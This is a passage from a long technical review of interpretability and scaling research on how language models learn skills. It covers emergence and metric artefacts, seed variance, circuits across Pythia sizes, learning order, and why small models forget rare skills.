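The experiment also tested the shared pulse. The width and the size of the drop changed little with learning time, and a single shape accounted for 86.3% of the variation among the aligned average pulses.

But this control can't show that learning is stepwise in language. A model that can't finish the calculation has to guess among 23 answers, which gives a loss of about 3.1 nats, and once it can, the loss falls to zero. As with parity, partial knowledge does little to reduce the loss on this task, but it often reduces the loss somewhat on ordinary text.

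### Changing the order of the data

Wang and colleagues next tested whether they could use learning times to speed up training. They estimated the learning times of a billion tokens with a reference model of 290 million parameters, then ranked stretches of text by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000, they trained on more text from the top of the ranking and less from the bottom. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original data.

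This is better evidence than another reconstruction, because the researchers used the learning times to change what happened next. It shows that these times identify text the model can currently learn a lot from. The result doesn't require sudden learning, since text on which the loss is falling steadily would be just as useful.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth power law to the loss on each stretch of text and used it to predict where the model would improve most. Training on more of that text gave a speedup of about 12%. A stretch contains many tokens, so its average loss can be smooth even if the loss on single tokens drops suddenly. Still, the speedup was about the same with or without looking for such drops.

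The gains were far larger in the arithmetic task than on text. When Wang and colleagues moved 10 percentage points of the training data from easy examples to those the model was about to learn, the model reached the target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, depending on when they made the change. It learned the examples earlier, but the peaks of their pulses stayed the same. The gains may differ partly because each arithmetic example has a single answer token, while a stretch of text mixes tokens with many learning times.

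### Whether the metric creates the jump

Sudden jumps on benchmarks are a different kind of evidence, since a benchmark score may combine several tokens. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For a five-token answer:

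| Each token right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

If larger models steadily get more tokens right, the score for complete answers stays low for a while and then rises quickly. Counting wrong tokens shows the steady improvement. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts usually scores zero on a hundred questions.

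Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. The jumps largely disappeared when they counted wrong tokens, and even the small models did better than chance once the tests were large enough. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a suitable threshold. They claim that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that language models can't have any.

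The GPT-3 data came from only four models, the largest with 26 times as many parameters as the next. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between the two largest models, and that a logarithmic plot makes the rise look smoother than it is. The rise is large, but the gap in size between the two models is too wide to tell from these results whether it was sudden.

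The loss on a single token avoids much of the problem, because it has no pass mark and doesn't require several tokens to be right together. It can also reveal gradual progress that a probability hides. Suppose that a model chooses between two tokens and that its score for the right one rises steadily relative to the wrong one:

| Advantage of the right token | Its probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
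| −4 | 2% | 4.02 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

The probability rises along an S-shaped curve, although the underlying change is steady. The loss falls from the start and then levels off. If a token's loss has a long plateau before it drops, as in many of the examples from Wang and colleagues, the logarithm alone doesn't explain the plateau.

Measuring loss on single tokens only partly prevents gradual improvement from appearing as a plateau followed by a steep drop, because predicting one token may require several internal steps. For example, a model might need to get five steps right to find an answer, and otherwise guess among 23 options. As its reliability on each step rises from 10% to 30%, its loss falls only from 3.14 to 3.08 nats, but a rise from 70% to 90% reduces the loss from 1.59 to 0.50 nats.

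Schaeffer and colleagues also assume that the loss per token falls smoothly with model size. The average loss does fall smoothly, but the loss on single tokens may not, and the quanta hypothesis is about this possibility. Schaeffer and colleagues call the hypothesis interesting and leave open whether it is true.

### Jumps under continuous metrics

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), accuracy on two large multiple-choice tests began to rise only after a model's average loss had fallen below a certain value. The same turning point appeared in the probability of the right answer and in the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in another family of models, so a continuous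 metric removes only some jumps. However, the 2024 paper plots performance against average loss rather than model size, so its result doesn't show a sudden change with size.

Berti and colleagues describe two more studies, which had conflicting results. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed artificial biographies into web text and found sharp transitions with model size, even in the loss on held-out data. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any. However, public models differ in their data and training, so combining them could hide a jump that would be clear within one model family.

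Another reply, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), discusses emergence in the sense used in complexity science. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, it counts an ability as emergent only if researchers can find a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains it. On this view, a sudden improvement in performance, such as a sharp drop in the loss on a token, would be neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

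### What chance adds

Michaud and colleagues suggested that several runs at each model size could show whether the mean loss on an apparently monogenic token falls smoothly or in a step. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has since given a reason why the mean wouldn't be enough.

In one study, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. The smallest models all failed. With at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs succeeded and others failed, and few fell in between. As size increased further, the share of successful runs grew gradually. A curve based on one run per size could therefore be smooth or have a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

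Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in each answer. This measure is continuous, and the runs still formed two clusters, so the split didn't come from all-or-nothing scoring. They found something similar with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies of it, gave each one random weights in the last attention layer and output layer, and continued training them on news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others didn't. The two groups also appeared in the loss. With the same data, all copies of a model three times as large learned the format.

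Averaging the loss on a single token over several runs can make all-or-nothing learning look gradual. Suppose the loss on a token is 5 nats in a model without a skill and 1 nat in a model with it. If 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 runs have the skill at four successive sizes, the mean loss is 4.2, 3.4, 2.6 and 1.8. The mean falls in a straight line, though the loss in each run is always either 5 or 1. With only one run at each size, a sharp drop is also ambiguous, because a smaller model might have learnt the skill with a different random seed.

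Researchers would need to look at how the losses are distributed across runs at each model size. Two clusters, with the share of runs in each changing as size increases, would support a discrete skill, while a single cluster that moves steadily downwards would support gradual learning. The repeated runs in PolyPythias would be enough for a first attempt. Losses on ordinary text may vary less between runs than the results Zhao and colleagues studied, since they tested models on longer sums than those in training or rebuilt part of the network. Three similar runs from Wang and colleagues also suggest less variation, but they followed a single model size through training and compared only selected tokens.

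## Which behaviours appear at which model sizes

Few studies have tested small enough models to find the size at which a behaviour disappears, so a list of behaviours by model size has to combine several kinds of evidence. A good test score shows that a model has an ability, but a cluster shows only that the model treats certain predictions alike, whether or not they are correct.

### The smallest models

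The smallest model of ordinary text known to show any of these behaviours has 3 million parameters. Baker and colleagues found that it contains induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text. *Embryology of a Language Model* describes a structure for counting spaces in a model of the same size. Li and Sreedhar's model of simple stories, with 11.5 million parameters, learned to end sentences and order adjectives, although both scores later declined.

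Pythia-14M has the longest list, because Gordon and colleagues published labels for nearly all of its 510 clusters. Besides those already described, there are clusters for:

- the article "an", separate from the clusters for "a"
- "his" and "he" after a mention of a man
- "are", "were" and "have" after a plural noun
- months and seasons
- units of time after the word "many"
- "True" and "False" as answers to maths problems

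Other clusters each reflect a single source in the training data. One contains `HOU`, part of the address paths in Enron's company emails, and another contains `pone`, a journal code in medical references. Pythia-14M responds distinctively to such narrow details even though it has only 1.2 million non-embedding parameters.

These clusters include predictions with a high loss, so they can't show that Pythia-14M chooses the right pronoun or verb. A missing cluster also doesn't show that the model lacks an ability, since no cluster is labelled as induction, which even smaller models can do. Michaud and colleagues found that Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, but they grouped predictions in no other Pythia model, so their result doesn't show that smaller models can't do this.

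### Pythia-14M's clusters in larger models

If the clusters reflect more than the quirks of one small model, their members should also be close together in other models. Gordon's team calculated susceptibilities for the same text in five larger Pythia models, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept each cluster's members fixed and used the links from each larger model to measure the cluster's conductance, which is roughly the share of its links that lead outside it. Conductance was well below 1 for the clusters in all five models and close to 1 for random sets of predictions.

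This is a fairer test than measuring conductance in Pythia-14M itself, where the algorithm had searched for sets with low conductance. But random sets are a weak baseline, because an average cluster contains 976 of the 780,000 predictions, and a random set of that size would keep only about 0.1% of its links inside. A cluster with a conductance of 0.8, meaning that four-fifths of its links lead outside it, would still do far better.

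Comparing each cluster with random predictions of the same token would be more informative. Suppose a larger model responded to all commas in much the same way. A cluster of commas from email headers would then keep a fairly low conductance, even if the model no longer distinguished them from other commas. Gordon and colleagues don't report this comparison. They plot a value for every cluster but don't list the ones that weakened, so the result supports persistence overall but doesn't show which behaviours persist best.

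Starting from the smallest model also means that the test can't detect anything new. If a skill first appears at 160 million parameters, the predictions that need it may be scattered across several of Pythia-14M's clusters or belong to none. Finding such a skill requires clustering the larger model's own responses, which Gordon and colleagues also did:

| Model | Clusters found | Parts measured |
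|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Almost all the clusters in the larger models had a recognisable theme, but most of these themes had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A literal reading of the table implies that larger models have fewer components, which is unlikely because they predict text better. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier as more parts are measured, and that responses to more patterns may blur the boundaries between clusters.

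The number of parts can't fully explain the differences in cluster counts, because Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M both have 56 parts, yet the algorithm found 104 fewer clusters in Pythia-70M. Poor sampling is a plausible cause, given the problems that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how many skills each model has, and this method has not yet identified a set of components that appear only above a certain size.

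### Three simple predictors of behaviour

One can also ask how much of a model's behaviour is predictable without identifying any skills. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied this in over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They included all the Pythia sizes, two sizes of GPT-2 and small models with two other architectures. For each word in a large set of English sentences, they calculated three quantities:

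- **Frequency:** how common the word is in the training text.
- **N-gram probability:** how often the word follows the words just before it. The main analysis used 5-grams, which take up to four preceding words into account.
- **Semantic similarity:** how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words in its context, measured with word vectors from a separate program.

They then fitted a weighted sum of these to the probability that the model gave the word:

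$$\log p_{\text{model}} \approx a\,\log p_1 + b\,\log p_5 + c\,s + d$$

Here $p_1$ is the word's frequency, $p_5$ its 5-gram probability and $s$ its semantic similarity to the context. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the constant $d$ are the same for all words but differ between checkpoints.

Every model went through the same three phases. First, the weight on frequency rose sharply, and the weight on similarity rose with it. Next, the weight on frequency fell while the weight on 5-grams rose. Finally, the weights began to settle. The phases generally came earlier in larger Pythia models, but the larger GPT-2 model reached them later than the smaller one.

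In smaller models, the weight on word frequency falls less after its peak, and the weight on 5-grams rises less. Their predictions end up matching 5-grams nearly as well as larger models' predictions do, but stay closer to word frequency. A small model is therefore more likely than a larger one to predict a common word where a rarer one fits the preceding words better.

The formula fit the models' predictions best early in training, when the weight on frequency was highest and the models had learned little more than which words are common. At that stage, it explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The fit later fell, most in the largest Pythia models, but remained above 50%.

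These results are more compatible with separate skills than the 98% figure suggests. The single 5-gram probability in the formula summarises a huge table of phrases. Knowing that "States" follows "United" and that "on" follows "based" could be two quanta, but the formula would count both under the same weight. The shift towards 5-grams in larger models could mean that they have learned more of the rarer phrases one by one, or that they gradually make better use of context.

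The test words also exclude much of what the clusters contain. Each was a whole word in a sentence with no capital letters after the first word, so the analysis leaves out punctuation, code and line breaks. The context was a sentence rather than a document, so the models had little opportunity to copy from far back or infer line width.

Even so, the three predictors provide a useful baseline. If a model gives the words in a cluster about the probability that the formula predicts, the cluster may reflect only knowledge of common phrases. A model should do better than the formula at predicting the name in an HTML end tag, because the matching opening tag may be much more than four words back. Checking all 510 clusters would show whether larger models exceed the baseline on more of them, but it would require extending the formula to tokens other than words.

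### Circuits that recur across sizes

A circuit is the set of components, mainly attention heads, that a model uses for a particular task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits across Pythia models before most of the clustering work existed. They used four tasks:

| Task | Example text | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
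| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

The seven models tested ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All except Pythia-70M tended to reach the same level of performance by the end of training. Pythia-70M never learned to identify the indirect object, and its verb agreement got worse late in training. Otherwise, models of different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of text. Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in most models, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning. The two largest models learned the indirect-object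 task more slowly than models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Tigges and colleagues looked for the circuits in five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In each model, they sought the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of its performance when they replaced the signals in all other connections with signals from a misleading text, such as one in which Mary gives John the drink.

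In the indirect-object task, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. A second group uses this information to direct attention away from "John". The last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", or makes the repeated name less likely. In the four models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, most of the measured effect at each step generally passed through the expected heads, and the heads in the last step accounted for over 70%. However, Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names.

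A model can keep a skill during training even when the attention heads that perform it change. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed.

Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing as evidence for the quanta theory. All Pythia models train on the same text, so each skill is equally frequent for all of them, and they should learn the common skills at similar times. The evidence is weak, because how well a model learns a skill could also depend on how often the text requires it if the learning is gradual. Tigges and colleagues also chose simple tasks that even small models could learn, and they caution that models might solve harder tasks in more varied ways.

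In later work, Ji and colleagues traced a harder behaviour through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The model had to close nested brackets of four types, such as `([{`, in the right order. They identified a five-stage circuit, but describe the learning as gradual and partial. At the end of training, the model chose the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time.

How well Pythia-1B has learned this depends on the scoring. Opening brackets made up 77% of its errors, though they are usually also allowed at that point. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first in 86% of cases. With a pass mark of 80%, Pythia-1B would count as having the ability only under this second scoring.

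### The implicit curriculum

Tigges and colleagues studied only Pythia and noted that their results might not hold for other model families. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order of learning in four families, using models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They left out smaller Pythia models because they performed poorly. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that use them.

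The researchers designed 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word and naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks combined several steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating the Spanish word "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. The prompts for many tasks included worked examples. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

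The models learned the tasks in similar orders. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early in all models. Changing between capital and small letters came next, then word forms, then translation, and finally the harder tasks and combinations.

This agreement depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 50% or 80% of each model's best score, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. They argue that such thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach half of a poor final score very early. But fixed thresholds may overstate the agreement. All the tasks a model never learned tie for last in its order, so two models can agree partly because they fail at the same tasks.

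The evidence that parts come before combinations is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that in 54 of 76 cases, the combination emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in three, all of which involved finding a first letter, it came before both. The simple version of that task may have been harder than the combinations, because it used whole phrases while they used single words.

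Many of the 54 cases would also be expected if the model improved smoothly at everything. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and its errors are independent. It then gets both right only 72% of the time, so each step passes the 80% threshold but the combination does not. The combination passes only when each step is right about 89% of the time. The order in which they pass therefore doesn't show that the model learned the parts as separate units and then joined them.

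Another limitation is that Liu and colleagues' checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, and a part and a combination that emerged at the same checkpoint still counted as being in the right order. The data therefore can't show the order of skills learned as early as the heads that Tigges and colleagues followed, most of which appeared within the first 8 billion tokens.

A further experiment suggests that models may need to learn to combine steps as well as learn the steps themselves. Liu and colleagues predicted each combination's learning curve from the curves of other tasks with similar activations. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the error rose in every model, by an average of 13.5 points. The curves of other combinations therefore provide information about a combination's learning curve that the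 curves of its parts don't. This fits Minniti and colleagues' proposal that some skills build on others, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that their simple tasks are the smallest units of what a model learns.

### Order during training and order across sizes

In the quanta theory, skills appear in the same order during training as they do as model size increases, from common to rare. But a skill could take a lot of text to learn and few parameters to store. It would then appear late in training even though small models can learn it.

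Michaelov and colleagues provide the broadest link, finding that both longer training and larger size shift predictions from word frequency towards 5-grams. By this measure, a small model at the end of training resembles a larger one that hasn't finished its second phase. The resemblance is in averages over many thousands of words, so it doesn't show that the two models have the same skills.

The evidence on single abilities is much more limited. Of the tasks Tigges and colleagues studied, Pythia-70M clearly failed to learn only indirect object identification. In larger models, the heads that copy names appear after 2 to 8 billion training tokens, often later than the induction heads they indirectly depend on. This fits the prediction, but it is only one case.

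Liu and colleagues found that small and large models learn tasks in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.79 between Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B. This correlation does not measure the model sizes at which abilities first appear. A more direct test, possible with their data, would check whether the tasks that Pythia-410M never learns are the ones that Pythia-12B learns last.

### Inventory by model size

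The sizes in this table are total parameter counts. "Smallest tested" means that the study included no smaller model, so the behaviour may also exist below that size. Most entries are marked this way, so the table can't be used to rank the behaviours by the model size they require.

| Behaviour | Smallest model in which it was found | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from earlier in the text | 3M (smallest tested) | Responses of attention heads | Baker and colleagues |
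| Counting spaces | 3M (smallest tested) | Map of susceptibilities | *Embryology of a Language Model* |
| Ending sentences, ordering adjectives | 11.5M (smallest tested), later declined | Test scores during training | Li and Sreedhar |
| Telling multiplication signs from marks for italics | Pythia-14M (smallest tested) | Susceptibility clusters | Gordon and colleagues |
| Line breaks in fixed-width legal text | Pythia-14M (smallest tested) | Susceptibility cluster | Gordon and colleagues |
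| Names inside HTML end tags | Pythia-14M (smallest tested) | Susceptibility cluster | Gordon and colleagues |
| Next item in a series, such as Tuesday after Monday | 31M (no known result for smaller models) | Attention heads that do this | Gould and colleagues |
| Naming something a story has already mentioned | TinyStories-33M (smallest tested) | Gradient group | Michaud and colleagues |
| Continuing a numbered list | Pythia-70M (smallest tested) | Gradient group | Michaud and colleagues |
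| Matching pronouns to names, choosing a later year, verb agreement | Pythia-160M at full level, Pythia-70M weaker | Test scores and circuits | Tigges and colleagues |
| Identifying the indirect object | Pythia-160M (Pythia-70M failed) | Test scores and a circuit checked by interventions | Tigges and colleagues |
| Copying a string, simple questions about pronouns | Pythia-410M (smallest tested) | Test scores | Liu and colleagues |
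| Closing nested brackets of four types | Pythia-1B, partly (smallest tested) | Test scores and a circuit checked by interventions | Ji and colleagues |

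## Why small models fail to keep rare skills

A small model may lack a skill because it is too small to represent it, because it has seen too few examples, or because training on other text keeps erasing what it learns. If the model is too small, no training will help. If it has seen too few examples, it should catch up with longer training. If it keeps forgetting, the same number of examples spaced closer together might be enough.

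In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that forgetting is an important and neglected cause, though they see the three explanations as complementary.

### What the scaling formula implies

They start from a common formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

More data reduces only the last term, so a small model with unlimited data still has an excess loss of $A/N^{\alpha}$ above the floor $L_0$. A larger model with limited data has both terms, but its total loss may still be lower. If so, the larger model has learned something from the data that the smaller one will never learn.

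Huang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.46$ and $\beta = 0.51$. They assume a separate exponent, 0.34, for models trained with the best split of a fixed amount of computation between size and data, but this doesn't follow from their formula. If computation is proportional to $N \times D$, the best split satisfies $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The data term is then 0.9 times the size term, and the excess loss is $1.9\,A/N^{\alpha}$, so the exponent is still 0.46, as with unlimited data.

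Their conclusion still holds if the larger model is big enough. In this table, the smaller model's excess loss with unlimited data is 1:

| Size of the larger model, relative to the smaller | Excess loss of the larger model | Can the smaller model catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | Yes |
| 4 times | 1.01 | Just |
| 10 times | 0.66 | No |
| 100 times | 0.23 | No |

The threshold depends heavily on the exponents. With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the larger model would need to be about ten times the size of the smaller one, rather than four times.

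The formula also contains a term that no amount of data can reduce, so it assumes part of the conclusion. Huang and colleagues concede that power laws need not hold in the limit. A formula for the average loss also can't show whether a small model lacks particular skills.

### Competition for neurons

To test what a small model leaves out, researchers trained simple networks on a mixture of up to 32 artificial tasks. The input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task is to reproduce its own subset of them, scaled by fixed factors. The network compresses the input to $N$ numbers in a layer that all tasks share, and a separate output layer for each task computes the answer. The shared layer can preserve only $N$ features of the input, so the tasks compete for its units.

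Huang and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that belongs to task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the amount by which feature $j$ reduces the loss on that task. Suppose that a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and that the features of both have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on:

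| Feature | Utility | Units needed before the network keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.85 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.21 | 2 |
| Rare task, first | 0.15 | 3 |
| Common task, third | 0.09 | 4 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.05 | 5 |
| Rare task, second | 0.04 | 6 |

A network with two units could learn the rare task's main feature if it trained on that task alone, but when it trains on the mixture, it uses both units for the common task. Complexity has a similar effect to rarity, because each feature has a lower utility when a task's importance is spread over many features.

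The trained networks followed this ranking closely. When each task had only one feature, a network with $N$ units learned roughly the $N$ most common tasks. Huang and colleagues trained six networks for a million steps, ten times longer than usual, and the loss on the tasks initially left out was still close to that of a constant guess. So in this setting, neither a shortage of examples nor an inability to represent an individual task explains why the networks failed to learn the rarer tasks.

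### How frequent examples undo a rare one

The simplest case has one unit and two tasks. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the unit's direction and the one that serves the common task, so that at 0° the unit ignores the rare task and at 90° it serves only that task. A rare example turns the unit slightly, to $\theta_0$. Each common example then turns it back. After $G$ common examples with step size $\eta$, the remaining angle is

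$$\theta_G \approx (1-2\eta)^G\,\theta_0$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, 82% of a unit's turn towards the rare task remains after 10 common examples, 13% after 100 and almost nothing after 500. If the next rare example comes after 500 common ones, the unit has to start again. In a simulation where 10% of examples were rare, a single unit served the common task. When there were two units, one specialised in the common task and the other in the rare task.

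In a network with many units, the combined gradient of the common tasks, $G_F$, has an upper limit:

$$\lVert G_F \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta_F}$$

$\delta_F$ is the loss the network has yet to remove on the common tasks, weighted by frequency, and $\lambda_1$ is the utility of the most useful feature for those tasks. Once a large network has mostly solved the common tasks, training on them can no longer move its weights very far, so what it learns from rare examples can accumulate.

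This explains the large network better than the small one. Once a small network has learned the best features it can for the common tasks, the average gradient from those tasks is also zero, however much loss remains. The gradient returns when a rare example displaces one of these features, and it is stronger the more useful that feature was. A rare feature survives only if it is more useful than the least useful common feature the network keeps. In a wide network, that common feature is of very little use, so a rare one can easily replace it.

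### Inserting new tasks into real text

Huang and colleagues next trained five language models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, using the design of the open OLMo models. They call the models 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, although the total parameter counts range from 7 million to 4.7 billion. The models differ mainly in width, and all have 16 layers except the smallest, which has 8.

To control how often a skill came up, the researchers invented two tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a label follows two of these tokens and shows whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means "true". In the addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100.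 Each task has 10,000 examples, and the researchers kept half for testing so that a model couldn't pass by memorising.

The frequencies ranged from $7.8 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$. For the comparison task, a batch has about 4.2 million tokens, so one example per batch is a frequency of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Over 50,000 batches, this is what the models would see:

| Frequency | Examples per batch | Times each training example appears | Result for the comparison task |
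|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100 | 1,000 | All sizes follow roughly the same curve |
| $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 10 | 100 | All sizes follow roughly the same curve |
| $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 10 | Smaller models stop improving, one size after another |

The curves plot loss on the task against loss on general text. At the two higher frequencies, a larger model learns both the task and general text faster, but a small model with the same general loss does about equally well on the task. At the lowest frequency shown, the larger model does better on the task even at the same general loss. This limits the claim in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that abilities depend on a model's average loss rather than its size, since two models with the same average loss can differ on rare skills.

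Raising the frequency from one example to ten per batch therefore removed the plateau, and took only about 40 tokens per batch. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a skill may teach it more efficiently than training a larger model.

The addition task was harder. Only the larger models, trained at the higher frequencies, showed grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and later learns to solve new ones.

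The smaller models' losses on the comparison task levelled off at different values, which suggests that some had learned part of the skill rather than all or none of it. A model that had learned the task stored the order of the 100 tokens along a single direction in its first layer. Replacing a token's position along this direction with another's changed the answer as expected in 96% of cases. A model that stored the order only roughly could get distant pairs right but close ones wrong, which would explain partial learning.

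### Measuring interference in the language models

To look for interference directly, Huang and colleagues inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They compared the direction of the gradient for the whole task with that of the gradient from all the other text, using the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients. The average cosine between the two was almost exactly zero in the 1B model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20M model, with a spread of 0.09.

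They interpret the second result as random collisions between ordinary text and the task. But a positive cosine means that learning from ordinary text would also reduce the loss on the comparison task, whereas interference that erased the skill should give a negative cosine. Gradients with fewer entries also line up by chance more often, and each neuron in the 20M model has only 192 inputs, compared with 2,048 in the 1B model. The measurement shows that ordinary text and the task affect overlapping weights in the small model, but not that the text erases the skill.

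Preventing the interference would provide stronger evidence. Some training methods remove the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's. If a 20M model learned the rare task with such a method and the same data, this would show that erasure had been the obstacle.

### Room for a skill or time to forget it

The quanta theory, in which a model's size determines how many skills fit, predicts much of what Huang and colleagues found. Larger models should learn rarer skills, more frequent skills should appear at smaller sizes, and longer training shouldn't help a model that has no room for more skills. A rare feature also survives interference under the same condition that places it among the $N$ most useful.

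The two accounts differ on whether the spacing of examples matters. If capacity is the only limit, a skill that makes up a fixed share of the data should be learned equally well whether its examples are spread out or bunched together. If forgetting matters, long gaps between examples should weaken the skill, especially in small networks.

Huang and colleagues tested this with the artificial tasks. They withheld the rarest task, about 0.06% of the data, for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch, which held about 20 examples after the shortest gap and about 390 after the longest. Longer gaps worsened learning at every width, but much more in narrow networks. Narrow networks lost what they learned from each batch before the next one, while wide networks kept part of it and built on it. Unlike the abilities that Li and Sreedhar saw fade late in training,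 the skill never became established in the narrow networks.

In a version of the experiment with the language models, the researchers kept the average number of comparison examples constant but varied the gaps between them, inserting one every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the loss on the task was higher with long gaps.

Bunching also matters because the training procedure for the artificial tasks limits how far the weights can move in one step. Even if the network forgets nothing, it may learn less from a single batch with 390 rare examples than from 20 batches with about 20 each. The final results alone can't distinguish this from forgetting. The decline between batches is better evidence of forgetting, because it shows the network losing what it has just learned.

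The number of skills a network can hold therefore only partly explains why it loses rare ones. The wide networks forget less because the rare feature doesn't have to displace a useful common one.

### Facts that appear all at once

Another experiment is further evidence that frequency matters, but it doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web text with invented biographies of 320,000 people. A 70-million-parameter model with Pythia's architecture memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 20% of the text, even after 512 billion tokens, by which point each had appeared about 3,000 times. The same kind of model began to memorise them when their share rose above 30%, so its size alone didn't prevent memorisation.

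Gu and colleagues attribute the result to limited capacity. A model that minimises its total loss should use its capacity where it reduces that loss most, so it should not memorise biographies that appear below a certain frequency. This threshold falls with model size, following a power law. But each biography appeared only once in about 170 million tokens, so the model may also have forgotten it between appearances. Both explanations can account for why training on a random subset of the biographies helped models memorise more of them. Each remaining biography appeared more often, so learning it reduced the total loss more, and the model had less time to forget it.

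In the same experiments, accuracy rose sharply with model size, from near zero to over 60%. The jump involved hundreds of thousands of separate facts, which became worth learning at about the same size because they were equally frequent. This also weakens the link between a sudden jump and a single quantum, since predictions may improve together because they are equally frequent, without relying on the same skill.

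### Simplifying the text

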